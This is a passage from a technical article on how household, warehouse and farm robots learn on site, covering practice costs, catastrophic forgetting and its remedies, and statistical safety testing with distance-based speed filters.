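Most policies have never learned to use such a record, so the researchers train a small extra network beforehand on sequences of attempts that get steadily better. To make these sequences, they first let the policy work alone, then have a person control the robot for the first third of each attempt, later for two thirds, and finally for all of it. Success in the recordings rises from 35% to 93% over these stages, and the extra network learns how a poor attempt should lead to a better one.

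While the robot works, this network reads the memory and adjusts the signals passing from the part of the policy that interprets images and language to the part that generates movements. All the weights stay fixed, including the extra network's.

Shi and colleagues had a real robot arm put fruit into a bowl or onto a plate. It made 15 series of four attempts with each fruit. The table compares its successes out of 15 with those of π0.5 without a memory.

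| Fruit | π0.5 alone | First attempt | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Starfruit | 6 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Grape | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| All (of 45) | 21 | 19 | 22 | 27 | 28 |

On the first attempt, with an empty memory, the robot did slightly worse than π0.5 alone. By the fourth it had seven more successes in 45, which could be luck. In larger simulated tests, with 128 randomized scenes for each of 12 tasks, average success rose from 51% to 63%. On the six tasks that the extra network had not trained on, it rose from 53% to 61%. A method that changed the policy's weights by reinforcement learning, using eight high-end processors, also reached 61% on those six.

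In another test, the arm had to put a power adapter on one of two coloured plates, but the instruction didn't specify which. The robot received only a score after each attempt, and its success rate rose quickly after the first score. An owner could teach a preference the same way, by answering yes or no.

This would take the owner a few seconds per attempt, whereas Shi and colleagues estimate that collecting the data for methods that update weights takes tens of minutes to hours and a lot of human effort. A home robot would also have to keep its memory from one day to the next. In simulation, a robot that loaded the record of an earlier session began at about 70% instead of 55% on one task and 85% instead of 65% on another, so saved records can help with the same task. The experiments don't cover months of mixed chores.

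### A dozen demonstrations

If the robot can't learn from its memory, people can demonstrate the task and fine-tune the policy on the recordings. The fine-tuned policy may work well only while the scene looks the same. After ordinary fine-tuning on 12 demonstrations, Syed and colleagues' robot arm succeeded in 127 of 150 trials (85%) under the original conditions. Its success rate fell to 32% with changes as small as a new tablecloth, differently coloured bowls or Diet 7UP in place of 7UP.

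Their own method trains an adapter and makes more use of past attempts. Training starts when the robot has succeeded in fewer than eight of its last ten attempts. The robot stores up to 50 successful and 50 failed attempts. At each training step, the software adds three of the successes and two of the failures, chosen because they most resemble the new example. The policy learns to imitate the successes, while a second training goal makes its internal representation of the situation less like those of situations that led to failure. The arm succeeded in 147 of 150 trials under the original conditions and did equally well under the changed ones.

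The 31 seconds that Syed and colleagues report for adaptation don't include all the human work. In one passage, they also give 31 seconds as the time taken to collect the 12 demonstrations, but that would leave less than three seconds for each. If a demonstration takes about a minute, including putting the objects back, the owner would spend closer to a quarter of an hour. Someone also has to mark each attempt as a success or failure, and the robot needs access to a powerful graphics card.

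Two New York University projects, both using a simple commercial robot called Stretch, show how on-site teaching compares with preparing for every home. For Dobb-E, in 2023, a person demonstrated a chore for five minutes with a hand-held gripper fitted with an iPhone, and the researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model for 15 minutes. The robot succeeded 81% of the time over 109 tasks in ten homes. Robot Utility Models followed a year later, with five policies that needed no training in the new place. They opened cabinet doors and drawers, picked up napkins and paper bags, and righted fallen objects, with an average success rate of 90%.

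The second project appears to favour pretraining, but its robots had help from a separate model that checked each attempt and had the robot try again if it had failed. They could also do only five tasks, whereas Dobb-E could try anything that someone could demonstrate in five minutes. At that rate, its 109 tasks took about nine hours of demonstrations. Pretraining once for everyone makes sense for common chores such as opening ordinary drawers, while five minutes of teaching is reasonable for a chore that only one household wants.

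### Days of practice

A robot trained only on demonstrations is seldom faster or more reliable than the person who gave them, but reinforcement learning can improve on the demonstrations. *Real‑World Reinforcement Learning*, a post about a method called RL-100, names the cost of real-world data as one of the two main obstacles. RL-100 therefore starts with human demonstrations, then lets the robot practise.

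Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, a company report from June 2026, describes the same approach for factory and warehouse jobs. The software adds a little random noise to the robot's movements, and a server adjusts the policy to make successful movements more likely. The robot gets a reward for completing the task, a larger one if it finishes quickly, and a small penalty for errors such as a missed grasp.

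| Job | Practice | Success before | Success after | Increase in hourly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over bottles | about 3 days | 80% | 98% | 85% |
| Lifting storage boxes | about 4 days | 77.6% | 98.9% | 129% |
| Feeding steel rings to a machine | about 5 days | 60% of grasps | 67% of grasps | 42% |

Humanoid ran this practice before delivering the robots to customers. It plans to use the same system at customers' sites and to treat each supervisor's intervention as a sign that the robot has failed.

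The robot could attempt between 15,000 and 27,000 box lifts in four days if it never paused, based on its average times before and after practice. A home robot that opened one drawer ten times a day would need more than four years to make 15,000 attempts. It could practise at night, but something would have to close the drawer after each attempt.

People can shorten the practice by helping. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a person corrected the robot while it practised, and it reached near-perfect success on precise assembly jobs after 1 to 2.5 hours. This is short enough for a customer's site, but someone skilled at steering a robot has to be there.

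A robot that learns on site may perform worse before it improves. Humanoid's engineers increased their robots' speed in steps. In one run, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 when the robot began working 25% faster, then rose again with practice. A company can tolerate such a drop in its laboratory, but a customer who needs boxes moved that day might not.

Practice also strains the hardware. Humanoid's robots have a wrist sensor that stops the arm when the force passes a set limit, and the arm then quickly retraces its last movements. A stop ends the attempt without the reward for success, so the policy learns to avoid hard contact. Humanoid reports that stops became rarer with practice. In a kitchen, however, a wine glass may break at a force the arm can easily withstand.

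Whether this practice has to happen on site depends on how well its results transfer. After practising only with water bottles, Humanoid's robot also handed over snack cans faster, raising output by 40%. The gain was 13% with small soft bags, which need a different grasp. Sunday claims that training its newer model, ACT-2, on the company's own robots also makes the model more reliable in homes it has never seen. If that holds generally, a company can do the days of practice once and include the result in the next release.

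### Checking that the robot has improved

In one of Humanoid's practice runs, the robot learned nothing useful, although its average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. The engineers had also let the original policy handle about one attempt in ten, and its reward rose just as much because the conditions had become easier.

In a home, too, a robot could easily seem better at tidying after a week of practice just because the children are away and there are fewer toys on the floor. To check whether the practice helped, the robot would have to use its old policy for some of the chores, even though it might do them worse.

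Checking whether a robot's new policy is better than its old one takes time when the robot does little work. If it makes 20 attempts a day and uses the old policy for two of them as a comparison, it takes about a month to be reasonably sure that a rise in success rate from 80% to 95% is real. A warehouse robot that makes thousands of attempts a day could collect enough data in an afternoon.

### When four hours of teaching pay off

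Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot does 20 tasks a day and succeeds at 80% of them. Someone spends four hours teaching it, and its success rises to 95%. The robot then needs three fewer interventions a day. If each takes five minutes, the teaching saves 15 minutes a day and pays for itself in 16 days. In general,

days to break even = teaching time ÷ (tasks per day × gain in success × minutes per intervention),

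with the teaching time in minutes. Here that is 240 ÷ (20 × 0.15 × 5) = 16.

If the site changes every two weeks and each change makes the lesson useless, each round of teaching takes four hours and saves only three and a half.

For a single household chore, the same four hours of teaching are hard to justify. A robot that makes one bed a day would save its owner an average of 45 seconds a day, so the owner would need 320 days to recover the time spent teaching it. If five minutes of demonstrations, as with Dobb-E, produced the same improvement, the owner would recover the time in a week. Homes therefore need methods that take very little of the owner's time, even if they work less well than a long training session.

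The benefit of teaching also depends on the alternatives. If a one-minute note could raise the first robot's success rate from 80% to 90%, four hours of teaching would add only five more percentage points. Teaching would then save one intervention a day instead of three, and the owner would need 48 days to recover the time spent. If the manufacturer fixed the same problem in a release the next month, the owner would have done better to wait.

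Accidents and testing delay the break-even point. If the robot knocks over a pot of paint during practice and someone spends an hour cleaning up, the robot breaks even after 20 days instead of 16. The formula can't sensibly account for injuries, so it is useful only for tasks where a failure is merely a nuisance.

### Warehouses built around the robot

Warehouse robots repeat the same tasks so often that on-site learning soon saves more time than it takes. If a robot lifts 2,000 boxes a day and four hours of teaching raise its success rate from 98% to 99%, it needs 20 fewer interventions a day. At five minutes each, that saves 100 minutes a day, which makes up for the teaching time in less than three days. Humanoid notes that a single facility can have hundreds of robots. If they do the same job in the same building, they can share the lesson, and the teaching time per robot becomes very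 small.

High reliability also matters more there. The imaginary robot would still fail 22 times a day at Humanoid's reported success rate of 98.9%, and twice a day at the company's target of 99.9%. Humanoid expects more practice to close this gap, because success on real robots has so far followed the same curve as in simulation, where it reaches 100%. But the last few failures may come from things the simulation leaves out, such as a cracked box or a worn gripper.

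A warehouse operator can often change the place instead of the robot, as Amazon does by keeping people out of the zone where Vulcan works. An operator can also install better lighting, fix the cameras in position or throw out damaged boxes. This provides the unchanging scene that the method of Syed and colleagues depends on. (The owner of the awkward drawer might also consider buying a new runner.)

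These changes make on-site learning easier but also less necessary. The more alike two warehouses are, the better a policy trained in one will work in the other. On-site learning is then useful mainly for adapting to each site's own mix of goods and equipment, and for gaining the last percentage point or so of reliability.

### Farms and the growing season

A farmer has less control over the workplace. A weeding robot has to tell carrot seedlings from weeds, and the appearance of both changes with growth, soil moisture and sunlight, so a policy that works in May may be unreliable by June.

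Researchers have tried to avoid retraining for every field. In *Fully Convolutional Networks with Sequential Information for Robust Crop and Weed Detection in Precision Farming*, Lottes and colleagues (2018) gave a network a series of images taken along the row rather than a single image. Because farmers sow crops in a regular pattern and weeds come up anywhere, the network could use the plants' spacing as well as their appearance to tell them apart. It worked well in fields that were not in its training data. The robot can observe the spacing in each field, so it doesn't need to learn it in advance.

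A new crop usually requires new training, but not from scratch. Bosilj and colleagues (2020) adapted networks trained on one crop to another and cut training time by up to 80% (*Transfer Learning between Crop Types for Semantic Segmentation of Crops versus Weeds in Precision Agriculture*). When they used quicker, less exact labels, made by correcting the network's own output, accuracy stayed within 2% of the level reached with careful labelling, so a farm might manage with a few hours of rough corrections.

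Both studies concern recognizing plants, which is most of the difficulty in weeding. Picking soft fruit also requires the right force and a path through the leaves, so the results are weak evidence about harvesting robots. Singh and colleagues describe one field case closer to farm work, in which a route learned on grass led into dense weeds. But most of their tasks came from defence and rescue, and their off-road vehicle's success rose by only 1.8 points.

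Learning by trial and error is harder in a field than in a warehouse. Humanoid's robot gets a signal within seconds showing whether a person has taken the bottle. A weeding robot that cuts down a carrot gets no such signal unless someone walks the row and checks, and a weed it damaged but didn't kill may take a week to grow back. By then the robot may have treated the whole field the same way.

The short season also limits the benefit. If a farmer spends four hours teaching the robot and saves 15 minutes a day over ten days of weeding a year, the first season saves only two and a half hours. But the same crop often returns the next spring. A farmer who keeps last year's adapter or labelled images could save more time than the teaching took by the end of the second season, provided the soil, the variety and the weeds are similar enough for the earlier training to work.

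## Whether learning a new site erases old skills

A weeding robot that trains on this spring's carrots may get worse at weeding onions. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, arises when someone trains the policy's weights or an adapter. Storing what the robot learns as notes or recordings avoids it, as does Skylark's method of saving successful movements, because the weights stay fixed.

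A toy policy with two weights shows how it happens. The policy decides how many centimetres to lift the front of a drawer before pulling:

lift = w₁ × (there is a drawer) + w₂ × (its runner is worn),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. Both weights start at 0, so the robot never lifts, which is right for good drawers. Engineers now train it only on the worn drawer, which needs a lift of 1. Both brackets are 1 for that drawer, so training raises both weights equally and stops when each reaches 0.5. The worn drawer opens, but the robot now lifts every good drawer by half a centimetre.

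Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1 would have worked for both kinds of drawer. Training did not find this solution because raising w₁ caused no errors on the new data. If the engineers mix in stored recordings of good drawers, a method called experience replay, every needless lift counts as an error and w₁ falls back to 0. In this example, even a tiny share of old recordings leads to the right answer, though training takes longer. A real policy uses the same billions of weights for thousands of movements, so engineers have to test whether a tiny share is enough.

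### Measuring what a robot forgets

Researchers measure forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in a robot's success on earlier tasks after it has learned later ones.

| Success at | After learning beds | After learning towels | After learning drawers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making beds | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Folding towels | – | 80% | 70% |
| Opening drawers | – | – | 85% |

By the end, the robot has lost 30 points on beds and 10 on towels, so

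backward transfer = [(60 − 90) + (70 − 80)] ÷ 2 = −20 points.

The measure leaves out drawers because the robot learned nothing after them. Some papers reverse the sign, and some average the loss over every later stage, which would make the loss on beds 20 points instead of 30. Scores from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable. The measure also makes poor learners look better, since a robot that never scored above 10% on a chore can't lose more than 10 points on it.

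### Three papers that seem to disagree

Three papers from 2026 appear to reach different conclusions about whether VLAs forget. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught two VLAs of about 3 billion weights, π0 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, ten simulated LIBERO tasks in a row by imitation, and repeated this for four sets of tasks. They trained π0's vision part fully and the rest through adapters, while for GR00T they trained only the part that generates movements. During each new task, the models also rehearsed 1,000 stored moments from every earlier task, up to 20% of its data. On average, π0 got slightly better at earlier tasks and GR00T lost less than three points, while three small policies trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points.

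Real arms did much worse without rehearsal. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained all 2.7 billion weights of π0.5 on five one-arm tasks in turn, and separately on five two-arm tasks. They scored each task out of 100, with partial credit for completed steps. After the fifth one-arm task, the robot scored 20 at stacking bowls, 0 at hanging up a cup and 20 at pressing a button, though it had scored almost perfectly on all three when it first learned them. It scored 85 at pushing a box, the newest task, which was the same as a robot trained only on that task, so testing the new skill alone would not have revealed the forgetting.

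The third paper, *Simple Recipe Works*, reports almost no forgetting even without old data. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an adapter for OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion weights. In their main experiments, the simulated robot learned five tasks in a row for each of three task sets. They then repeated one set with imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning.

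The table gives the change in points on earlier tasks, with a minus sign for a loss. For Liu, Kim and colleagues, it covers the two sets of tasks they also ran without replay.

| Study | Training | Without old data | With old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Kim and colleagues | Imitation, simulation | −56 to −76 | +7 to −8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, one arm | Imitation, real robot | −81 | +1.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues, two arms | Imitation, real robot | −69 | +1.9 |
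| Hu and colleagues | Imitation, simulation | −79 | not tested |
| Hu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, simulation | +2.4 to −1.0 | +0.2 to −4.5 |

*The CL triangle* (2026), a blog post comparing the three papers, concludes that all of them find severe forgetting under plain imitation and that a little old data fixes it. The first claim is correct. Even the "surprisingly resistant" models lost most of what they had learned when they were trained without any old data. GR00T lost about 75 points although its image and language parts were frozen, so freezing most of a network doesn't prevent forgetting if the tasks share the rest.

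The second claim is too strong because Hu and colleagues tested replay only with reinforcement learning, where there was almost no forgetting to prevent. The evidence that replay prevents forgetting in imitation learning therefore comes from the other two papers.

None of the three gives the number of test attempts behind each score. A loss of 80 points would be obvious after a handful of attempts, but the number of attempts matters for the small numbers in the last column. If each score came from ten pass-or-fail attempts at around 90% success, backward transfer over four tasks would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true change behind a result of +1.5 could be a loss.

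### How little old data is enough

The amount of old data needed depends on the model and on how much the tasks differ. When Liu, Kim and colleagues cut the stored data to 2% of each task, π0 lost 12 points and GR00T lost 18, averaged over three of the four task sets. The small policies lost around 50. On the fourth set, whose tasks differ most in scene and goal, π0 lost 23 points and GR00T lost 53. With 0.2% stored, both models forgot nearly everything.

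Zhu and colleagues needed to store less data. At a setting of 2%, the robot lost nothing measurable on earlier one-arm tasks, and at 0.2% it lost only nine points. However, the percentages in the two papers mean different things. Zhu and colleagues stored whole recordings and divided the total among all the tasks learned so far. By their formula, when the robot learned its fifth task, it had two recordings of each earlier task at the 2% setting and one at 0.2%. In the simulated study, 0.2% meant ten separate moments from a task. A complete recording shows the whole movement, so it may well help the robot retain a task better than ten unconnected moments would.

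How often the robot trains on old recordings also matters. When Zhu and colleagues drew 5% of the training batches from old recordings, the robot's performance on earlier tasks fell by 21 points, but at 20% it didn't fall at all. At 50%, performance on earlier tasks improved by nearly nine points, but the robot learned new tasks less well.

There is also evidence against replay. In *CLARE*, Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a policy equal amounts of old and new data, and it still lost 21 to 25 points in simulation and 17 on a real arm. Their policy had only about 200 million weights and much narrower pretraining than π0. This fits Liu, Kim and colleagues' finding that smaller versions of π0, trained from scratch, forgot more than larger ones. A small share of old data seems to prevent much of the forgetting when a large pretrained model learns fairly similar tasks. There is much less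 reason to rely on replay for a small model, or for chores as varied as those in a home.

### Why practice erases less than imitation

Reinforcement learning probably preserves old skills because the robot learns from its own movements. Imitation makes demonstrated movements more likely, even ones the policy would almost never have chosen, which can require large changes to the policy's weights. The reinforcement learning method that Hu and colleagues used only shifts probability among movements the robot already tries, so the policy changes gradually.

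The two methods also differed on five tasks outside the training sequence, where the model began with 51.5% success. Its success rate rose to 57.1% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.1% after imitation. For an owner, the drop after imitation would mean that a few lessons at home had erased much of what the manufacturer had taught the robot.

Reinforcement learning alone did not prevent forgetting. When Hu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the model lost 41 points on earlier tasks. Full training had changed some layers in many more independent ways than others. An adapter with much wider matrices than usual changed the layers in about as many independent ways on average, but the number varied less from layer to layer. Its changes were also about a tenth as large, and the model lost 0.6 points.

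A small policy with 12 million weights also failed. Its average success fell from 67% before the sequence to 13% after it. It lost only 11 points by the usual measure, mostly because it had learned so little during the sequence that it could forget. Hu and colleagues estimated how strongly training on a new task disturbed weights that mattered for old ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The small policy scored 0.16 and the large model 0.02. They attribute the difference to the number of weights, since a large network has many ways to change without affecting skills it has already learned.

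This recipe takes a lot of practice. In most of the experiments, the simulated robot made 10,240 attempts at each task, which could take a home robot years. The policy also has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. Hu and colleagues chose tasks on which the model already had some success. If a policy lifts a drawer once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 90% chance that it won't do so in the first 100. Practice can therefore improve a movement the robot already makes, with little risk to its other skills. But someone has to demonstrate a movement the robot never makes, and learning it by imitation brings back the problem of forgetting.

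### Keeping the old recordings

Replay needs little storage. The 4,000 recordings that Zhu and colleagues collected fill 35 gigabytes, or about 9 megabytes each, so 25 recordings of a task need roughly 220 megabytes. Training with replay took 25% more steps than training without it.

Getting the right recordings is harder. A robot can keep examples of the chores it has learned in its own kitchen, but it has none of the data the manufacturer used to teach it everything else. The company could ship a sample with the robot. At the same size per recording, 20 examples of each of 1,000 skills would take up 175 gigabytes, which is feasible. But companies may not want to hand over data that cost them so much to collect, and a list of skills doesn't fully capture a model's ability to cope with unfamiliar objects. The robot could instead send its new recordings to the company's server for training,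 but that brings back the privacy problem of fleet learning. Privacy also limits what the robot can keep at home, because if an owner deletes a recording, the robot can no longer use it to rehearse that chore.

Someone also has to decide what the robot rehearses. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, a setting that had prevented forgetting within each group no longer worked, and learning a one-arm task badly damaged the two-arm skills. They explain that the second arm stays idle in one-arm recordings, so training teaches the policy to keep it still. They solved the problem by rehearsing more often and drawing two-arm recordings twice as often as one-arm ones. They could do this because they had tested the two-arm tasks and knew which skills were getting worse.

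A robot can relearn some lost skills quickly. In a test by Liu, Kim and colleagues, π0 regained its best performance on an old task after 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small policy needed between a third and nearly twice as many steps as it had originally taken. Much of the skill evidently remained in π0's weights even when the robot could no longer perform it. However, the researchers retrained it on the full original data for the task, so a robot's owner would still need that data. The owner would also first have to notice that the skill was gone.

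### A new adapter for each task

Engineers can also avoid overwriting by leaving the existing weights alone and adding an adapter for every task, but the software then has to switch on the right one. CLARE chooses it automatically. For each task, engineers train a small extra network that compresses the signals inside the policy and then tries to rebuild them. It rebuilds signals from its own task accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. While the robot works, the software computes the error

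eⱼ = |x − Dⱼ(x)|

for every stored task j, where x is the current signal and Dⱼ(x) the rebuilt version. It then switches on the adapter that belongs to the smallest error.

CLARE uses the same errors to decide whether the robot needs a new adapter. If every existing network at a layer rebuilds the new task's signals badly, CLARE adds an adapter there. Otherwise it usually reuses an old one. In one simulated test, a stricter threshold for adding adapters cut their number from 60 to 16, with a slight drop in performance and almost no forgetting.

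Römer and colleagues taught a real arm five tasks and tested each ten times. The table shows success after the last task.

| Task | Replay | CLARE |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bowl on a plate | 60% | 90% |
| Stacking a bowl | 50% | 60% |
| Putting a moka pot on a stove | 10% | 30% |
| Closing a stiff drawer | 50% | 90% |
| Putting a Lego block in a drawer | 30% | 50% |

Each score comes from only ten attempts, so the individual numbers are shaky. CLARE's success with the moka pot went from 20% to 50% and back to 30% as the robot learned other tasks. But CLARE came out ahead on all five tasks, and in simulation it also retained 40 tasks learned in a row, while replay lost 23 points. CLARE did not make the robot much better at learning new tasks. Right after learning each one, the real arm succeeded 62% of the time with CLARE, 60% with replay and 68% with ordinary training of all the weights.

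Each task increased the model's memory use by about 2%, and the whole system added less than three milliseconds to each decision. If memory use kept growing at that rate, 50 local tasks would double it. Training took five hours per real task on a powerful graphics card. The system can also fail in a new way, by choosing the wrong adapter, which could easily happen with a worn drawer that looks just like the ones above and below it. The company would also have to retrain all the adapters whenever it replaced the shared weights.

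### Averaging the weights

A third remedy needs neither old data nor extra weights at run time. In RETAIN, engineers fine-tune the policy on the new task and then average the result with the old version. Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, give the formula

θ = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × θ_new,

where θ stands for all the weights and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the new version to keep. For the next task, the engineers start from the averaged weights and repeat the process. This amounts to applying each lesson at a fraction α of its full strength.

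In the toy policy, averaging with α = 0.5 gives two weights of 0.25. The robot would lift good drawers by a quarter of a centimetre, which halves the damage, but it would lift the worn one by only half a centimetre, which may not open it. A large network can do better, because its behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Yadav and colleagues report that on real robots, their policies succeeded about 40% more often than the best earlier fine-tuning methods when the new task involved unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or camera angles.

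RETAIN did less well in an outside test by Hu and colleagues. When they combined it with reinforcement learning, average success in the three sets of tasks was 4 to 17 points lower than with reinforcement learning alone, and forgetting was no lower. Reinforcement learning alone caused hardly any forgetting, so RETAIN had little to reduce, but the test does show that averaging can make a robot learn less from new training.

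The main drawback is having to choose α. Yadav and colleagues tried several values in a separate test scene and kept the best. For the real robots, they compared 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In a home, somebody would have to test each version on the new chore and on some old ones. The robot also has to keep the old weights until tests show that the new ones work.

### Keeping the same scale for movements

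Some apparent forgetting may come from the way software scales a robot's movements. A policy typically outputs numbers in a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, and the software converts them to real movements using the range of movements in the training data. Suppose the largest movement is 40 centimetres in the first task and 10 in the second. An output of 0.5 then means 20 centimetres in the first task and 5 in the second. If the software changes the scale with every task, the shared weights are trained on conflicting meanings for the same number.

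Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of setting the scale: a separate scale for each task, the first task's scale throughout, and separate scales in training but the first task's scale in testing. Using the first task's scale throughout worked best for both one-arm and two-arm tasks. This method needs no extra memory or computing, but the first task has to cover a wide enough range of movement. A scale set while the robot was learning to press a button might not suit folding a duvet.

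Zhu and colleagues also criticize the simulated studies for calculating the scale from all the tasks in advance. A robot in a home can't do that, because nobody knows what it will have to learn next year. A manufacturer could instead choose a wide scale before selling the robot, but delicate movements would then occupy only a small part of it.

### The rare skill that an average hides

An average over many tasks can look reassuring while one skill disappears. Suppose a robot has 20 earlier skills, one of which is stopping when a person steps in front of it. After a week of learning in a new home, its success at stopping falls from 95% to 15%, and its success at each of the other 19 rises by two points. Backward transfer is then

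(19 × 2 − 80) ÷ 20 = −2.1 points,

which most papers would describe as almost no forgetting. Liu, Kim and colleagues themselves caution that a single forgetting score can obscure what happens to individual tasks.

The tasks in the papers on π0 and GR00T, the real arms, reinforcement learning and CLARE involve objects such as bowls, mugs, drawers, towels and taps. None of the tasks requires the robot to stop for a person, so we can't tell, even from the detailed scores, whether training on a new chore would erase that response.

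A rare safety response may be more easily erased than an ordinary chore. Recordings of a new chore will seldom show anyone stepping into the robot's path, so they do little to maintain the response. The recordings might even weaken it, because an owner demonstrating a chore often stands right beside the robot, and the policy could learn to keep working with a person close by.

Random replay offers little protection for rare skills. If one old recording in 1,000 shows the robot stopping for a person, a random sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including one. Engineers would have to deliberately store such recordings and rehearse them far more often than they occur, much as Zhu and colleagues did with two-arm tasks. Reinforcement learning may not preserve the habit of stopping either, because a robot that is rewarded for finishing quickly and meets nobody during practice gets no reward for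 stopping.

Quick relearning doesn't help much here either. An owner will soon notice if the robot can no longer fold towels, but may not find out that it has stopped yielding to people until somebody is in its way. Only a test after each update would reveal the loss earlier.

A safety envelope avoids part of the problem, because training the policy can't erase a speed or distance limit that separate software enforces. But some safe behaviour depends on the policy understanding the scene. A robot about to close a drawer has to notice a child's fingers inside and wait. A force limit would make the injury less severe, but only the policy can recognize the fingers in time to prevent it.

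## How safety is tested and kept when behaviour changes

After each update, a tester could put a dummy hand in a drawer and check that the robot still waits before closing it. But passing once is weak evidence that the robot is safe, and a robot that trains every night would need to be retested every morning. This difficulty is one of the better arguments for frozen models. Supporters of on-site learning reply that the most important safeguards should not depend on the learned policy.

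### Five kinds of harm

A robot can cause harm while it practises. If it tries a new way of opening a drawer, it may pull the drawer off its runners and onto somebody's foot. A robot with a frozen model doesn't practise in the customer's home, so its owner avoids this risk.

Robots with frozen models still get updates, so a faulty update can hurt people even if no robot ever practises in a home. The same fault can reach a whole fleet.

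Slow drift is harder to notice. If each night's training makes a robot pass people one centimetre closer, it will pass them 30 centimetres closer after 30 nights. Testers would miss this if they compared each version only with the previous one, so they also need to compare it with a fixed reference version.

Some robots will learn bad lessons from people. A careless owner may demonstrate carrying a knife with the blade pointing forward, and a hostile user may reward dangerous behaviour on purpose. A manufacturer can restrict who may teach the robot, store each lesson separately so that it can be deleted, and prevent any lesson from changing the safety limits. Researchers have paid less attention to deliberate interference than to collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with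 fewer on cybersecurity.

Finally, an update can cause harm even if it improves the robot. Suppose a robot has always stopped at the kitchen door, so the family lets a toddler play just inside. The new version handles doorways better and drives straight through. It may score higher on every test, but the family still relies on the old behaviour. The company could warn owners about changes in a tested release, but it can hardly describe how one robot's weights changed overnight.

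### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a robot completes n tasks without a harmful event. If the tasks are independent and each has the same chance p of causing harm, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 trials without a harmful event. This is 3 divided by the harm rate, and the 3 is used because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If one harmful event occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

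A robot that does 50 tasks a day would need 600 days to complete 30,000 trials. If its weights change every night, each version gets only 50 trials, and even a day without failures leaves an upper bound of nearly 6% on the failure rate. The robot may be much safer than that, but 50 trials are too few to show it. A thousand robots running the same version would complete 30,000 trials in under a day.

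Even a large fleet can't demonstrate very low rates of harm this way. At a rate of 1 harmful event in 10,000 tasks, a robot doing 50 tasks a day would still cause one about every 200 days, which might be acceptable for chipped cups but not for burns. A thousand such robots would need to run the same version for 600 days to show a rate below 1 in 10 million.

Ordinary work also contains few of the situations that matter most. If a child's fingers are in the drawer once in 100,000 tasks, there is a 74% chance that 30,000 tasks include no such case. Staged tests are much more efficient. If the robot waits for a dummy hand 300 times out of 300, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. Multiplying this by 1 in 100,000 gives an upper bound of about one accident in 10 million tasks, provided that the dummy resembles a real hand and the estimate of how often children do this is right.

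After a robot learns on site, there is no reliable way to say how much of the earlier safety evidence still applies. Supporters of on-site learning could argue that most of it should, because each night's version differs only slightly from the last, and that may often be true. But in the experiments on forgetting, training on a few new tasks sometimes erased old skills almost completely.

Testers can also compare two versions of a policy instead of trying to prove that either is safe. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops a statistical test for this that can use partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, instead of only success or failure. The test can show with relatively few trials that a new policy does better on average, but a rare injury would hardly change that average.

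### A speed limit that depends on distance

Because the safety envelope is separate from the learned policy, it can stay the same while the policy changes every night. Testers then mainly have to verify the envelope.

A control barrier filter is one way to build such an envelope. It checks each movement that the policy proposes and changes any that would break a limit. A simple filter limits the speed v at which a robot may approach a person:

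v ≤ k × (d − d_min),

where d is the distance to the person, d_min is the distance the robot must keep, and k sets how early it has to slow down. With k at 1 per second and d_min at 0.5 metres, the robot may approach at 1.0 metre per second from 1.5 metres away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 0.7 metres. If the policy asks for 0.8 metres per second, the filter allows it at the longer distance and cuts it to 0.2 at the shorter one.

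If the person stands still, a robot that starts 1.5 metres away and always drives at the limit will be 0.87 metres away after one second and 0.64 after two. It keeps slowing down and never reaches 0.5 metres. This is true of any policy as long as the sensors and brakes work, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the policy chose its movements.

For a robot arm, the filter picks the permitted movement closest to the one the policy proposed, so the arm can often slide past an obstacle instead of stopping. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter of this kind to π0.5 without retraining the model. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, and depth cameras locate it. The software then encloses the object and the gripper in separate ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and keeps the ellipsoids from touching.

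The method was tested in 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. When the gripper was free to move and turn, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked over objects that then blocked its view of the target.

Hu, Liu and colleagues prove mathematically that their filter keeps the gripper from hitting the obstacle, but the proof assumes that the software has identified and measured the obstacle correctly. Most of the remaining collisions happened because the software identified the wrong object, misjudged the obstacle's position or underestimated its size. The filter protected only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could still hit things.

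### When the filter gets in the way

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of filter with two VLAs on a real robot arm. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket and close a small drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct path. The table gives the share of 20 runs in which the arm finished the task without a collision.

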